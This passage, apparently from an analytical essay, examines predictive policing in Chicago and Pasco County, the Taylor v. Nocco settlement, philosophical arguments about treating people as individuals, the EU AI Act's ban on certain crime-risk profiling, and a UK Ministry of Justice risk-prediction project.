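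The researchers found no good evidence that the list had provoked more shootings. Listed people had more recorded contact with officers, but this didn't explain the additional arrests. The police offered another explanation, that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If they were right, a forecast that someone might be killed had become a reason to suspect him of shooting somebody else. This may have improved justice by identifying more offenders, as Saunders and colleagues suggest, but the study counted arrests, not convictions, and an innocent man on the list could do nothing to avoid the suspicion.

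None of this shows whether the warnings worked, because few people received one. The district that sent letters had less than 5% of the people on the list. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings. Most commanders only told officers to contact the people on it. Earlier studies of similar warnings, known as focused deterrence, had found promising reductions in community violence, but in those programmes police and local people chose whom to warn without a statistical model.

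Of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, three were among the 426 people on the list. The model's builders later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That rate is much higher than the general population's, but 71% of the group did not become involved.

The police stopped using the models on 1 November 2019. The federal grant period had ended a month earlier, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department had no plan for continuing without the money or the university's help, and had not obtained the algorithm. The inspector general also criticised the scores as unreliable. The police hadn't updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who obeyed the law during that time would have kept the same score. The police continued custom notifications after they stopped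 using the models, but chose the recipients in other ways.

### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County in 2011 and introduced a programme called intelligence-led policing. Its 2018 manual, quoted in a petition published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that it "attempts to eliminate crime before it happens." *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), a Tampa Bay Times investigation, describes how the office chose its targets. A computer gave people points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. It raised their scores if they missed court dates, broke probation or appeared in at least five police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts reviewed the highest scorers by hand and picked about 100 "prolific offenders," whom the manual described as "not likely to reform."

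In five years the programme targeted almost 1,000 people, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on them. One target was Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles from carports almost a year earlier. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, although he already had a probation officer. They acknowledged more than once that he wasn't getting into trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was a target.

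The checks also led to penalties for other people. Deputies fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her backyard. Another parent, Robert Jones, wouldn't make his son and a friend come outside after deputies saw the friend smoking. "We couldn't get the kids," a former corporal recalled. "So we arrested the dad." Prosecutors dropped the charges. The corporal was suing the office, so he had a motive to describe it harshly, but some of the office's own records support him. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers later found an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison."

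Many visits were polite. Two parents among the 21 families McGrory and Bedi interviewed had no complaints about the deputies and appreciated their help with difficult teenagers.

Pasco's deputies made all three kinds of threat. The clearest deterrent threat is in a letter that the Pasco Sheriff's Office (2021) sent to people it had listed. The letter offered help with problems such as addiction and unemployment, promised to remove the designation after two years without criminal activity, and warned of consequences for anyone who kept offending. Under these terms, people could avoid the consequences by obeying the law. But the office also said it would share their names with prosecutors and federal agencies "effective today," before they had a chance to show whether they would obey it.

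The visits themselves were closer to the punitive threat. Dalanea Taylor had been to prison for offences she committed as a girl. She had gone nine months without another arrest when deputies told a family friend that they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years." Nothing she did that day or the next could stop them. The office called the programme preventive, but wrote in its manual that the strategy would fail if offenders didn't "feel the pressure." Zedner, writing for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, grants that the idea of prepunishment has one merit: it helps us recognise the punitive side of measures that officials call preventive. The sheriff could say that most of his targets had committed real offences, but the courts had the authority to decide the punishment for those offences, and his deputies were adding to it.

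The code citations are harder to classify because the violations, such as chickens and long grass, were real. A resident who breaks a local rule is liable to the usual fine, whatever the reason for the deputy's visit. To find out whether the forecast was also a ground for the penalty, we can ask whether the deputy would have cited her if nobody in her house had been on the list. In one video described by Wilson, a deputy tells a plaintiff that he and his colleagues are citing her because her son is on the list, so the forecast about him was the reason for the citation and her long grass only gave them the opportunity.

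Deputies used citations as leverage too. When they came looking for Rio one night, his 19-year-old sister told them he was out. A deputy threatened to cite her for not displaying house numbers unless she let them search for him. She said there were numbers on the mailbox, but eventually let a deputy in. As with blackmail, even a right to issue the citation wouldn't have entitled the deputy to trade it for a search. She could have faced the same demand even if she had broken no law.

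The office defended its methods by pointing to a fall in burglaries and thefts. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. In its response, published by the Tampa Bay Times, the office argued that neighbouring forces used similar methods, so the regional decline was evidence that those methods worked. Showing that the methods worked would require a comparison with places that didn't use them. Even that comparison wouldn't separate the effect of identifying repeat offenders from the effect of tactics such as measuring their parents' grass.

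### The lawsuit and the settlement

In 2021 Taylor and three parents of listed children sued, represented by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. The firm's *Complaint* (2021) argued that the government can't punish people, or their friends and families, for crimes they "haven't committed."

In *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the written policy was not unconstitutional on its face. The parents had claimed a "right to personal guilt," a right not to suffer for what somebody else does, citing an earlier case in which a school board had suspended children for their parents' misconduct. The judge rejected this claim, partly because the parents hadn't distinguished this right from their right to family life, and partly because they bore some responsibility for each citation. He left other questions for trial, including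 whether the checks had gone beyond an ordinary knock at the door and whether deputies had retaliated against the parents for their children's crimes.

The parties settled in December 2024, just before trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that some checks at the plaintiffs' homes, including visits at night, exceeded the permission that any member of the public has to knock on a door. It also states that checks interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty and interfered directly and substantially with their family relationships. The sheriff promised not to return to a substantially similar programme, and a risk fund for Florida sheriffs paid the plaintiffs $105,000.

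Wilson, writing for the Institute for Justice, calls this an admission that the programme violated the Constitution in three ways. The agreement is more qualified, since it also records that the sheriff denies liability. On the third point, the government may interfere with someone's liberty if it follows due process, and the agreement doesn't state that the deputies failed to follow it. The sheriff's office told Reason that it "will never apologize for keeping our community safe" (*Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit*, 2024).

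The concessions concern how deputies treated the plaintiffs at their homes, not whether the office could use a forecast to decide whom to visit. The number of checks had already fallen from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022, and in January 2023 the office began identifying "focused offenders" instead. According to the court, the new programme uses no objective scoring and still allows checks, though not random ones. Dropping the score doesn't necessarily help the people concerned, because a deputy's unwritten judgement is also a forecast and is harder to challenge.

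### The right to be treated as an individual

Many people object to both programmes because they think police should treat everyone as an individual, not as a member of a risky group. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that this objection needs more care, because evidence that seems to be about an individual also depends on generalisations. For example, we trust an eyewitness because people with a clear view are usually right about what they saw. He holds that treating someone as an individual means considering the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics.

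This defence of prediction does not justify what happened in Pasco. Deputies kept visiting Rio and Taylor despite having excellent individual evidence that both were staying out of trouble. Chicago's models likewise counted an arrest the same way whether or not a court later acquitted the person. Both practices fail Lippert-Rasmussen's standard because they ignored information, but a police force could meet that standard by keeping better records.

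In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), Renée Jorgensen interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, which better records alone can't provide. Her view allows statistical prediction, but only if people can anticipate which facts will count against them and can avoid those facts by their own choices. She also argues that police should not treat unchosen characteristics, or the effects of social injustice, as evidence that someone has broken the law.

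Chicago's first model fails this test badly, because a person can't control whether a stranger who was once arrested with his friend is murdered. Being shot, which raised people's scores in later versions, is hardly a choice either, nor is witnessing the crimes that put someone in five Pasco police reports. A score based only on recent convictions would do much better because, if the courts are accurate, people can avoid convictions by obeying the law.

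A critic of Jorgensen could answer that if being shot predicts being shot again, the police would be foolish to ignore it. That seems right when they are deciding whom to offer protection. Saunders and colleagues make the related point that mistakes matter much less when the treatment is harmless than when it is invasive. Jorgensen's condition is more persuasive when the forecast brings a burden, such as repeated visits or harsher charges. Even then, meeting it wouldn't be enough to justify punishment, because a person may choose to do something that predicts crime, such as spending time with people who commit it, without committing any crime himself.

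Michael Tonry argued in 1987 that prediction raises fewer ethical problems in policing than elsewhere in criminal justice, partly because an impartial judge reviews police decisions before anyone is punished. Saunders and colleagues reply that courts had not reviewed the use of predictions to single people out for more police attention. In Pasco, for example, police visited Rio's family 21 times, and no judge had to approve the visits.

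### European law and British research

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, even if nobody acts on the result, when the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data. According to the Act's preamble, people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour," and characteristics such as nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car aren't enough on their own.

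The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The article also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. According to the preamble, the ban doesn't cover tools that look for suspicious transactions or predict where customs officers will find drugs, if they don't profile individuals. Police systems that assess a person's risk of offending on a broader basis are generally "high-risk" under the Act, so they are lawful but subject to requirements such as human oversight.

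It is unclear how the ban would apply to programmes like the American ones. Chicago's first model predicted who would be killed, but the article covers only predictions of who will offend. In Pasco, analysts made the final selection by hand, so the office could argue that it didn't rely solely on profiling, and a simple points system might not count as AI at all. Whether the article applies also depends on how officials make a forecast, regardless of what they do with it. It could therefore prohibit a forecast that leads only to an offer of help and allow one that leads to nightly visits, which other laws would have to address. The article doesn't mention the police either, so an employer in the EU might break it by using an AI system to predict whether a worker will steal, based solely on the worker's private messages.

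In Britain, the campaign group Statewatch revealed in April 2025 that the Ministry of Justice was working on a project originally called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. Researchers were using probation and police records to see whether they could better identify people at risk of committing serious violence. Statewatch said the data included people with no convictions and sensitive details such as histories of self-harm. The ministry denied using data about unconvicted people and said the project was for research only, concerned the risks posed by people on probation, and would lead to a published report.

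According to the ministry, the research had not led to threats or penalties against anyone. If probation officers later used such a forecast, they would apply it to people already serving sentences for real offences, who are subject to some supervision anyway. A high score might justify seeing one of them weekly instead of monthly, as long as the extra meetings were useful and ended when the sentence did. It wouldn't justify punishing that person for homicide.
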